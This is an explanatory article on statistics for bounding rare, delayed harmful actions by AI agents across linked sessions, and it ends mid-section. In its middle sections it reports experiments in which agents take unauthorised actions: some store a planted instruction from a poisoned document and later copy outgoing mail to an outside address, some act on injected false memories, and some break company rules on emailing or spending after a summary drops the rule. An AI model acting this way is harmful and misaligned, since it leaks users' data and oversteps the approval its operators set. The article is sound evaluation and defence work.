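# Statistical design for estimating rare, delayed failures in multi-session AI agent tests

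## Sessions, campaigns and the quantity to be estimated

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions such as reading files, sending messages, running code and changing records. Many agents now keep notes or files between work sessions, so what an agent stores in one session can affect what it does weeks later. A multi-session test puts such an agent through a series of linked sessions and records whether it does anything harmful. If the harm is rare and tends to come late, the tester has to decide how many series to run and how long to make each one, then work out what they can conclude if they see no harm. Most of the tools for this come from reliability engineering and from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

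### What a multi-session test consists of

A *session* is one stretch of work by the agent, after which the software clears the agent's conversation context. Commercial products define sessions the same way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, a programming agent, begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can see at one time). Instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself carry over. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general arrangement, a directory of files that the model can create, read, update and delete across sessions.

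*Persistent state* is everything that carries over from one session to the next, including memory. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases, also covers reusable skills, tool state, session summaries and artifacts that pass between agents. Persistent state also includes lasting changes to the agent's environment, such as emails it has sent. The protocol in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) carries both the memory store and the state of the applications into the next session. It does not repair the damage from earlier errors, and the score includes any later failures that result from them.

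A *campaign* is a series of sessions, linked by persistent state, that starts from a fresh copy of the agent and its environment. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) report 400 such runs, spanning 50 to 200 sessions. Memory in these runs is updated as M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t)), where M(t) is the memory at session t, H(t) is that session's dialogue, and U is the memory system's rule for writing. Each session's memory therefore depends on all earlier sessions.

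Some multi-session benchmarks don't let the agent build that chain itself. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) has 161 tasks in which people role-played the earlier sessions, so the agent inherits a history it did not make. Such a test can show that an agent reads its history badly, but not that something the agent writes in session 3 causes trouble in session 15, which is the case of interest here.

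A campaign's score here is yes if it contained at least one *failure*, meaning a harmful or forbidden event that the testers defined beforehand, and no otherwise. Testers have to watch the whole campaign to score it. Merin and colleagues check the final state of the database, the agent's reply and its tool calls, and they point out that a correct final state can hide earlier errors. If an agent shares a confidential file in session 6 and withdraws the link in session 7, a check of only the final state after session 20 would miss the failure.

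*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to detect violations. For office assistants, a language model read the request, the retrieved memories and the reply, and marked the case 0 or 1. It agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 cases, but a disagreement rate of about 9% makes it a crude measure of an event that may occur once in a thousand campaigns. For agents with access to a computer's files, the researchers planted unique strings in configuration and credential files, and counted a violation if any string appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its tool-call log. This method is unambiguous, but it detects only the kinds of leak the researchers anticipated.

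### The running example

Suppose an office agent with persistent memory handles mail, calendar and expenses for one employee. It works one session per working day, and a campaign lasts 20 sessions, or about a month. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a possible failure in which an imported note contains an instruction to use a different company in expense summaries. The agent keeps this as a default rule and, in a later session, names the wrong recipient in a routine summary. The developer lists severe unauthorised actions, such as paying out money, destroying records or sending confidential material outside the firm without the employee's approval. The developer wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 campaign in 1,000 contains such an action.

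The claim's *horizon*, the number of sessions it covers, is 20, so it gives no assurance about session 21. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also not especially demanding. If 5,000 employees at a company each had such an agent, a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would mean about five campaigns with a severe unauthorised action every month.

### Three quantities that look alike

The developer could report a failure rate in at least three ways, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

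*Failures per session* is the total number of failures, including repeats, divided by the number of sessions. The *campaign failure probability* is the probability that a campaign contains at least one failure within the horizon. The *hazard* is the probability of failure in a given session if no failure has occurred before it. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, which can change from one moment to the next. The chapter uses the term only for first failures, and uses a separate "rate of occurrence" for systems that fail, are repaired and fail again. This distinction suits agents because an agent with a bad rule in its memory may repeat the same failure every day.

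The hazards fix the campaign failure probability. To finish 20 sessions clean, an agent must get through the first, then the second having got through the first, and so on. Writing h(t) for the hazard at session t:

P(20) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(20)]

This holds even though the sessions influence one another, because each hazard is conditional on there having been no failure in earlier sessions. If the office agent had the same hazard in every session, a campaign failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would correspond to a hazard of about 1 in 20,000 per session. But an agent with zero hazard in the first 19 sessions and a hazard of 1 in 1,000 in the twentieth has the same campaign failure probability.

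The number of failures per session does not determine either of the other two quantities. The four agents below are invented, and their failure rates are set far above the developer's target to make the numbers easy to read. Each agent averages one failure per 100 sessions over a 20-session campaign.

| Agent | Hazard | Campaigns with a failure by session 5 | Campaigns with a failure by session 20 |
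|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1% in every session | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| Early | 20% in session 1, then none | 20% | 20% |
| Late | None until session 20, then 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Repeating | 2% in session 11, otherwise none; once it fails, it fails in every later session | 0% | 2% |

A five-session test would record no failures for the late agent, although a fifth of its campaigns end in failure. The repeating agent matches the others on failures per session only because each bad campaign contributes ten failures, and its campaign failure probability is a tenth of the late agent's. Whether that makes it safer depends on the harm. If every leaked document does new damage, the number of failures matters. The developer in the running example has defined events so serious that even one is too many, so the quantity to estimate is the campaign failure probability. The hazards matter because they show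 how long a campaign must be to reveal a failure.

Hazards can be uneven in practice, at least within single runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a 20-step task by agents on eight older models. At each step the agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. The overall failure rate was 17.6%, and the initial rate was 6.2%. With a constant hazard, the same overall rate would require just under 1% per step, so the initial rate was more than six times that.

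It is hard to recover the hazard from averages afterwards. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard as a task goes on, so that their success rate decays exponentially with task length. He later withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the hazard falls. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion either. Suppose some tasks are dangerous throughout and others are safe throughout. Most runs on the dangerous tasks fail early, so the surviving runs are mostly on safe tasks, and the pooled hazard falls even though the hazard within each task is constant. A hazard that rises within every task can produce the same curve. These results concern single tasks of different lengths,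 but the same problem applies to campaigns, so the tester should record the session in which each first failure happened, since it can't be recovered from averages.

### Why one average score per task cannot answer the question

Most agent benchmarks report a mean success rate per task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this number leaves out much of what matters in use. An agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random, and a formatting error lowers the score as much as a deleted file. They propose twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The metrics draw on fields such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

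One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Two agents with the same 50% overall success rate can therefore score 0 and 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases.

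They keep safety out of that overall score. They call violations a "tail phenomenon" and note that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a respectable average. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the mean severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This is a sensible summary of risk, but it combines how often violations occur with how severe they are, and the office claim requires the two to be kept separate. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1%.

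The design of the runs is the larger obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to measure consistency, and nothing carried over from one run to the next. Repeating session 1 five times gives five observations of h(1) and none of h(15). The sample is also small for this purpose. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, they used the 26 tasks without known grading errors, which makes 130 repeated runs per model. An agent that failed in 1 run in 1,000 would complete all 130 without failing about 88% of the time. This is not a fault in the paper, which set out to compare models under ordinary variation and did not try to bound the probability of a rare event.

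Linking the sessions doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the multi-session benchmarks mostly score whether the agent completes its tasks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks of memory-guided action do not test whether the agent's use of its memory is properly controlled, including whether anyone can delete or roll back what it has stored. In *MOMENTO*, the model with the best pass rates completed 78% of tasks in at least one of three runs and 48% in all three. These rates are useful to know, but they have almost no bearing on how often the assistant sends money to the wrong company.

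### What a 95% bound promises

The developer observes only the results of a finite number of campaigns and must infer the campaign failure probability from them. An *upper confidence bound* is a limit that a fixed procedure computes from those results. If the whole test were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true probability in at most 5% of the repetitions. The developer makes the claim if the bound is below 0.001. For tests with no failures, the best-known shortcut for computing the bound is the "rule of three".

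The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many uses when all its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that the agent is safe enough, because the true rate either lies below the computed limit or it doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide by Sander Greenland and colleagues, lists the equivalent misreading of confidence intervals among the common errors. The error is hard to avoid even when explaining the correct interpretation. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found a 1999 study that gave, as the correct interpretation, a statement about where the true value "is likely to reside".

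Suppose developers test 100 agents, of which 20 meet the target of failing in fewer than 1 campaign in 1,000 and 80 miss it. The procedure wrongly clears at most 5% of the 80, or up to four agents. If it also clears half of the 20 good agents, then up to four of the 14 cleared agents, or 29%, miss the target, even though every test used 95% confidence. If only four of the 100 agents met the target, the wrongly cleared agents could outnumber the rightly cleared ones. To turn the bound into a probability that a particular agent is safe, developers need a prior distribution, which describes how likely that was before the test and cannot come from the campaigns alone.

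The guarantee from a simple bound also requires the campaigns to be *independent*, meaning that, given the true rate, the result of one campaign carries no information about the result of another. Sessions within a campaign are not independent because they share persistent state, so 1,000 campaigns of 20 sessions do not amount to 20,000 separate trials. Whole campaigns can also be dependent if they reuse the same tasks or documents. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs by the evaluation group METR in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

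Test conditions can also differ from deployment conditions. In its *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ and need different calculations. Accuracy in deployment may differ from both. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one of their test sets from requests that had already produced violations in a pilot, and they caution against reading the resulting rates as prevalence in use. The office agent's developer worries instead about underestimating the failure rate. If the simulated mailboxes contain fewer misleading notes than real ones do, the bound can be valid for the simulated office but too low for the real one.

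## How failures come to appear only after several sessions

An agent can work safely for weeks and then fail because of something that happened in its first session. The *delay* is the number of sessions from the cause of a failure, or from the start of the campaign, to the failure. Experiments on agents with persistent state point to three sources of delay. The agent may store an item that has no effect until a later request retrieves it. Its memory may change slightly in every session until its behaviour is noticeably different. Or a single event, such as an automatic summary of old notes, may delete an instruction that kept the agent from doing harm.

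The hazard has a different shape for each source. The table below uses invented numbers for the office agent, chosen so that 100 in 100,000 campaigns fail by session 20 in every row.

| Source of delay | Hazard | Failed by session 5 | By session 10 | By session 15 | By session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 1 in 20,000 in every session | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Stored item that matters only at month end | Zero until session 20, then 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
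| Gradual change | Rises by the same amount each session | 7 | 26 | 57 | 100 |
| Loss of an instruction after session 10 | Zero, then 1 in 10,000 per session | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If the developer stopped every campaign after session 10, the test could catch half of the failures in the comparison row, about a quarter of those that come from gradual change, and none of those in the other two rows. Running more 10-session campaigns would not help with those two rows.

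The experiments measure two easily confused kinds of deterioration. The agent may lose competence, by forgetting a fact or failing a task, or it may act harmfully, by doing something forbidden. The first can lead to the second, since an agent that forgets a spending limit may overspend. But the office developer's claim is about severe unauthorised actions, so a fall in recall does not by itself count as a failure.

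### A stored item waits for a trigger

A *trigger* is a condition, such as a certain request, that must occur before a dormant cause produces a failure. For a failure of this kind the hazard is a product of three probabilities, each taken over campaigns that have not failed so far:

h(t) = m(t) × q(t) × u(t)

Here m(t) is the probability that the harmful item is in persistent state at session t, q(t) is the probability that the session contains the trigger if the item is there, and u(t) is the probability that the agent acts on the item when both are present. The hazard is zero if any of these is zero. When the trigger comes on a fixed date, the hazard is zero except for a spike on that date. When the trigger is equally likely in any session, the hazard rises to a low plateau once the agent has stored the item.

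Suppose that in one campaign in 100 the office agent picks up the bad expense rule from an imported note in its first session, then has a 1 in 10 chance of following it each time it writes an expense summary. If it writes only one summary, in session 20, the probability that the campaign fails is 1 in 1,000. If it writes one every fifth session through session 20, it has four chances to fail, and the probability is about 3.4 in 1,000. The agent is equally prone to the error in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often the firm needs a summary.

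*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) describes a test with this structure. The agent could search a store of company documents, write to a memory and send email. Leong planted text among the documents instructing the agent to send copies of outgoing mail to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up company rules and save them. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked it to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The instruction could reach the fourth session from the first only through persistent state.

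Leong scored storage and execution separately. A run counted as storage if the memory contained the outside address when read back after the first session, and as execution if the agent sent mail to that address in any session. The test covered 29 endpoints (hosted model versions) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 40 runs for four of them and ten for each of the rest. Seven endpoints sent the mail in at least 90% of runs, and eleven more did so less often.

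The remaining eleven never sent it, but the separate scores show that they did not all stop at the same point. Eight stored the address in at most four runs out of ten. The other three, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, stored it in 40, 33 and 31 of their 40 runs, respectively. Counting calls to the memory tool would have made this difference harder to see, because three of the eight called the tool in most runs but saved something other than the address.

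Zero failures in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Only one of the 120 runs across the three endpoints contained a sent email. The user had asked only for a draft and had given the agent no project news to put in it. Leong then changed the fourth session so that the user supplied three updates and asked the agent to draft and send the email. After this change, GPT-5.4 copied in the outside address in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. The 9% limit had applied only to the original request, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a claim about deployment on a test result.

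The follow-up is limited because Leong wrote the new request after seeing the first results. The request also supplied both the missing content and the missing permission to send, so the follow-up can't show which omission had held the agents back. GPT-5.5 failed in none of 10 runs on the first day and 8 of 30 on the next, a difference that chance could explain.

The agents' notes also seem to have mattered. With GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the new request, the agent sent mail to the outside address in 11 of the 17 runs where its memory held a plain forwarding instruction. It sent none in the other 23 runs, including those where it had noted that someone should verify the rule first. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that the content of the memory after session 1 is a strong predictor of what happens in session 4.

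The dormant item need not be in the agent's memory. In a separate experiment, Leong removed the memory-reading tool in the last session, and GPT-5.1 went back to the document store, found the planted instruction again and sent the mail in 74 of 99 runs. A tester who inspects only the agent's memory could miss a cause stored in a shared folder.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how strongly the later behaviour depends on the trigger. In their attack, a doctored document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user. Models that managed their own memory stored false memories meant to steer the agent's actions at rates ranging from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. The researchers then put the false memories into the store themselves, opened a new session and gave the agent a request either related or unrelated to the false memory.

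After a related request, the memory system retrieved the item in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and the agent acted on 60% to 89% of retrieved items. After an unrelated request, those rates were 13% to 18% for retrieval and 6% to 17% for action. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the two rates gives about an 81% chance of acting on a stored item after a related request and 1.8% after an unrelated one. The hazard between triggers may therefore be low but not zero. If the 1.8% applied independently in each of 19 unrelated sessions, nearly 30% of the campaigns with such an item would fail without a trigger.

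The full chain, including storage, succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases after related requests and in at most 5% after unrelated ones. Both studies measured harmful actions that required an attacker. An accidental error in a note could lie dormant in the same way, but neither study tested this.

### Small changes accumulate

When an agent changes gradually, failures can develop without any single session containing an attack or an obvious error. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes on how they completed past tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new task, while the underlying model stays the same. They built agents on seven models and first had them collect notes only from harmless work, such as 812 website tasks or 269 household tasks in a simulator. They then gave the agents harmful requests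 and measured the share they carried out.

When the agents worked from a fixed set of notes, that share rose for every model on all three safety tests. On a set of 100 browser requests, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 657 web cases, the rises were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone could explain some of the individual differences, but it can't plausibly explain a rise in all 21 comparisons.

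Longer prompts can make a model less careful whatever they contain, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the browser requests, compared with 51% when it used notes it had built up as it went along. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that the notes mostly described how to get a task done, which made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused.

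In runs where the agents kept adding notes, the researchers repeated the safety tests every 10 or 20 steps. Unsafe responses rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. One agent, built on Qwen3-32B, ran for more than 800 steps, and its rate of unsafe responses went from about 52% to over 55%. Each of those measurements has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it is hard to say whether safety keeps declining over such a long run. If unsafe responses do climb early and then plateau, a test campaign of moderate length would show most of the change.

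These percentages measure how often the agent complies once it receives a harmful request, because the testers supplied one every time. In use, the hazard is the probability that such a request arrives in a session multiplied by the probability that the agent complies. GPT-4o's change from 37% to 50% would raise the hazard by about a third, however rare the requests are. That increase is modest compared with the changes Leong produced by rewording one request.

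Evidence on loss of competence covers much longer periods. In the 50-session runs of AgingBench, the benchmark in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu and colleagues asked agents the same kinds of factual question at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. They compared ten memory systems and separated four kinds of decline:

- *Compression*: the system drops a detail when it writes or rewrites its memory.
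- *Interference*: the fact is still in the store, but similar entries crowd it out.
- *Revision*: the fact has changed, and the agent gives an old version.
- *Maintenance*: an operation on the agent, such as replacing its model, removes something it had kept.

With GPT-4o mini, three systems that keep rewriting a compact memory had lost 76% to 88% of the test facts by session 50. A system that kept the raw history lost none of them, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries piled up. It seldom answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. When a fact had changed, two other systems gave an outdated version 87% of the time. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-6 Luna reduced the loss from 76% to 9% in a system where the model manages its own notes, but increased it from 88% to 97% in a system that periodically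 consolidates its memory.

Zhu and colleagues scored answers to questions, so none of these failures is a harmful action. A wrong answer about a budget could lead to one if the office agent then paid the wrong amount, but their curves don't measure how often wrong answers lead to harmful actions.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) examined how success rates decline as single tasks get longer. It analysed 10,664 runs by nine older models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations or following a hidden chain of links. Seven of the nine models followed a chain of two links every time, but at 16 links none succeeded in more than a third of runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was r^H, where r is the reliability of each step and H is the number of steps. This curve implies a constant hazard of 1 − r per step.

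Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and took this as a sign that the hazard rises. That inference is doubtful because the hazard concerns only runs with no earlier error, whereas average accuracy includes steps taken after an error. Mittal reports that agents seldom recover from a first error, which would lower accuracy late in a run even if the hazard never changed.

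These are errors of competence, made in steps within one task with no break between sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the number of steps in a task and the ability to keep information between sessions as logically independent. It also lists a general theory of reliability over long horizons as an open problem. Without such a theory, there is no good reason to apply a per-step decay rate to sessions.

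### An event removes a constraint

Agent software often has to replace older parts of its history with a summary so that the rest fits in the context window, a step called *compaction*. A summary that serves the current task well can still leave out a standing rule, because the rule is old and unrelated to that task.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents broke a rule after compaction. In each test session, the agent was given a rule, did a long stretch of ordinary work, and then received a request that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke it, for instance by sending an email to an address outside the firm. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times in every condition, for 1,323 runs in total. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates from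 0% to 59% across models.

Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. These included some runs in which Chen had tampered with the material to be summarised. Chen then tested the cause directly on one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible, even in a long history without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when Chen used the same summary and put the rule back.

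Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms by only 6, since models tend to refuse plainly dangerous requests without being told to. An email to an outside lawyer, by contrast, looks harmless if the rule requiring approval is missing from the agent's context. Violations rose by 62 points for a ban on emailing outsiders, 43 for a spending limit and 14 for a ban on deleting production databases. Preventing two of the office developer's three severe events, unauthorised payments and leaks of confidential material, depends on company-specific rules.

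Each of Chen's runs was a single session, but the same loss can occur in a multi-session campaign when software condenses an agent's stored notes. In a smaller test with company-specific rules, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry, but had no effect when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that the software preserves. In the main test, restoring the exact text of the rule after every compaction reduced violations to zero.

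In a single campaign, the hazard jumps when the rule disappears and stays high until something restores it, but the average over many campaigns can appear to rise gradually. Suppose the office agent's software compacts its notes after sessions 5, 10 and 15, and each time has a 10% chance of dropping the approval rule. The rule is then missing from 10% of campaigns after session 5, 19% after session 10 and 27% after session 15. The average hazard rises in small steps, although each affected campaign lost the rule all at once. Chen also saw the average rise, with violations going from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Before fitting a curve to the hazard, a tester would want a log of when each compaction happened and whether the rule survived it.

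Replacing the model can be a similar event. Zhu and colleagues swapped the model that writes the memory at session 30 and compared the outcome with a matching run without a swap. In the consolidating system that started with Claude Haiku 4.5, the swap cut the share of early facts still in memory at session 50 by 64 percentage points. Some other combinations kept more facts after a swap, and systems that store the raw text barely changed. This is again loss of competence, because the missing items were ordinary facts. But a system that drops a budget figure when its model changes could drop an approval rule for the same reason. A developer who upgrades the model halfway through the month would not see this in campaigns that used one model throughout.

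### What the experiments leave unmeasured

The experiments on harmful action were designed to produce failures often enough to study. Leong made sure the agent would find the planted document, and Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack by automated search. Zhao and colleagues sent harmful requests every time, and each of Chen's sessions ended with a forbidden request. These experiments show that delayed failures occur and give a fair idea of how likely an agent is to fail once the cause and the trigger are both present. The developer also needs to know how often that combination comes up in ordinary office work, which no study here measured.

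The campaign failure probability depends mainly on how often a conflicting request arrives after a compaction. Suppose Chen's 30% is the chance that the office agent breaks a rule when this happens, whether or not the rule survived the compaction. If the sequence occurs in one campaign in three, the campaign failure probability is 1 in 10. If it occurs in one campaign in 30,000, the probability is 1 in 100,000. The developer's target of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to one campaign in 300, and the published results don't indicate whether the sequence would be more or less common than that in a real office.

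Leong used 2,520 control runs without an attack to check the detector for false alarms, and none produced a flagged email. This result doesn't measure the natural rate, because the runs were single sessions and gave the detector no attacker's address or sensitive text to find.

None of these studies varied the delay between storage and trigger. Leong always placed two ordinary sessions between them, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested false memories in a new session with no intervening work. It is therefore unknown whether a harmful item becomes less dangerous with age. The AgingBench results suggest that it might in some systems, because a memory that loses most of its facts by session 50 may also lose a bad instruction. A system that keeps everything would keep the instruction, though newer entries might make it less likely to be retrieved.

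Existing tests also do not combine long campaigns with scoring of harmful outcomes. AgingBench follows agents for up to 200 sessions but scores recall, while the tests that score harm in the agent's own work last between one and four sessions. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they checked safety at intervals with a separate set of requests, not by watching for harm in the agents' ongoing work. A campaign of 20 ordinary sessions that scores every severe action would fill part of this gap.

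## What a test with few or no failures shows

Suppose the developer runs n campaigns of 20 ordinary sessions each and finds no severe action in any of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The usual textbook margin of error doesn't help, because it is calculated from the observed rate and so is also zero. The developer can instead ask how high the true rate could be before finding no failures would be surprising.

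### The rule of three

If each campaign fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n campaigns are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 campaigns without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

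(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a publication reports a complication rate of zero.

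Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples above 30, where it is close to the exact formula. With 30 clean campaigns, the rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 10%, and the exact formula puts it at 9.5%. With 10 campaigns the limits are 30% and 26%, and with three they are 100% and 63%. The rule never makes an agent look safer than the exact formula does, because its limit is always higher.

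For the office agent, the bound has to fall below 0.001. Solving the exact formula for n gives 2,995 campaigns without a failure, or 59,900 sessions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number for tests made of single prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 12% chance of completing a set of that size without a failure.

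The n in the formula counts campaigns, because sessions that share persistent state are not independent trials. Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial when the expert chooses each probe based on the last reply. If 150 campaigns totaling 3,000 sessions produce no failures, the bound is 3/150, or 2% per campaign. Counting sessions instead would give 1 in 1,000, which is too low.

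Some software and papers use 3.7/n instead of 3/n because they calculate a two-sided interval rather than a one-sided bound. A one-sided bound allows a 5% chance of error, all of it for true rates above the limit, and −ln 0.05 is 3.0. A two-sided interval splits the 5% evenly between an upper and a lower limit, and −ln 0.025 is 3.7. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and no rate can be below it, so 3.7/n is a 97.5% upper bound. The developer only needs to rule out high rates, so 3.0 is the right constant. Using 3.7 would raise the requirement from 2,995 campaigns to 3,688. The limit of about 9% given earlier for Leong's 40 clean runs was two-sided, and the one-sided limit is about 7%.

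A bound also applies only to the event that the testers counted. The developer's list has three kinds of severe action. Bounding each kind at 3/n and adding the results would give 9/n, or 0.3% for 2,995 campaigns, even though the same failure-free campaigns bound the chance of any severe action at 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounded pessimism as a weakness of the 3/n rule. The developer avoids it by scoring each campaign once, for any severe action.

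### When some campaigns fail

The rule of three has no equally simple version for a test with failures, but the reasoning behind it carries over. If k campaigns failed, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. For one failure, the developer solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. This is the one-sided form of the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, which any statistics package can compute. In place of 3.0/n, it gives about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two. A single failure in 2,995 campaigns therefore raises the office agent's bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the developer can no longer make the claim.

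The next table gives the number of campaigns needed to bring the bound below each target. It assumes the campaigns are independent, and dependence usually increases the number needed.

| Target | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Sessions, if no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 5,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 59,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 599,120 |
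| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | about 60 million |

A target failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many campaigns. For a target of 1 in 1 million, a developer running 1,000 campaigns a day would need more than eight years.

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, but the error rate is often lower. With 2,995 campaigns and no failures, the developer gets the smallest bound possible for that number of campaigns, just under 0.001. If the true failure rate is 0.0009, the bound is always above it, so the bound's error rate is zero.

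### How often a good agent fails the test

The 5% limits the public's risk that a bad agent passes by luck, but the developer also faces the risk that a good agent fails. Suppose the office agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target. The chance that all 2,995 campaigns are clean is 0.9999^2,995, or 74%, so the agent has a 26% chance of failing the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

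Allowing some failures lowers this risk but makes the test longer. Each plan in the next table rejects an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 at least 95% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Campaigns | Sessions | Chance of rejecting an agent at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of rejecting an agent at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 59,900 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 94,840 | 69% | 8% |
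| 2 | 6,294 | 125,880 | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 155,040 | 54% | 1% |

For an agent that is ten times better than required, allowing one failure instead of none takes 58% more campaigns and cuts the risk of rejection from 26% to 8%. Allowing further failures reduces the risk less per added campaign. An agent that is only twice as good as required gains much less from the first allowed failure. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the developer would have to allow 12 failures in roughly 19,400 campaigns.

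The developer has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. Suppose the plan allows none, but one occurs and the developer extends the test to 4,742 campaigns. An agent that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 campaigns then has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it can pass either the original test or the extended one.

Failing a zero-failure test is also weak evidence that an agent is bad. An agent that fails in 1 in 1,000 campaigns has a 15% chance of exactly one failure in 2,995 campaigns, while an agent that fails in 1 in 10,000 has a 22% chance. A single failure is more likely from the better agent because the worse one would fail about three times on average. Kaur derives the general result that one failure in a long enough test favours the lower of two candidate rates. The developer still can't claim to have met the target after one failure, but scrapping the agent on that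 evidence would be a mistake.

### Zeros in published results

A reader needs to know the number of trials to turn a report of zero failures into an upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur looked through nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

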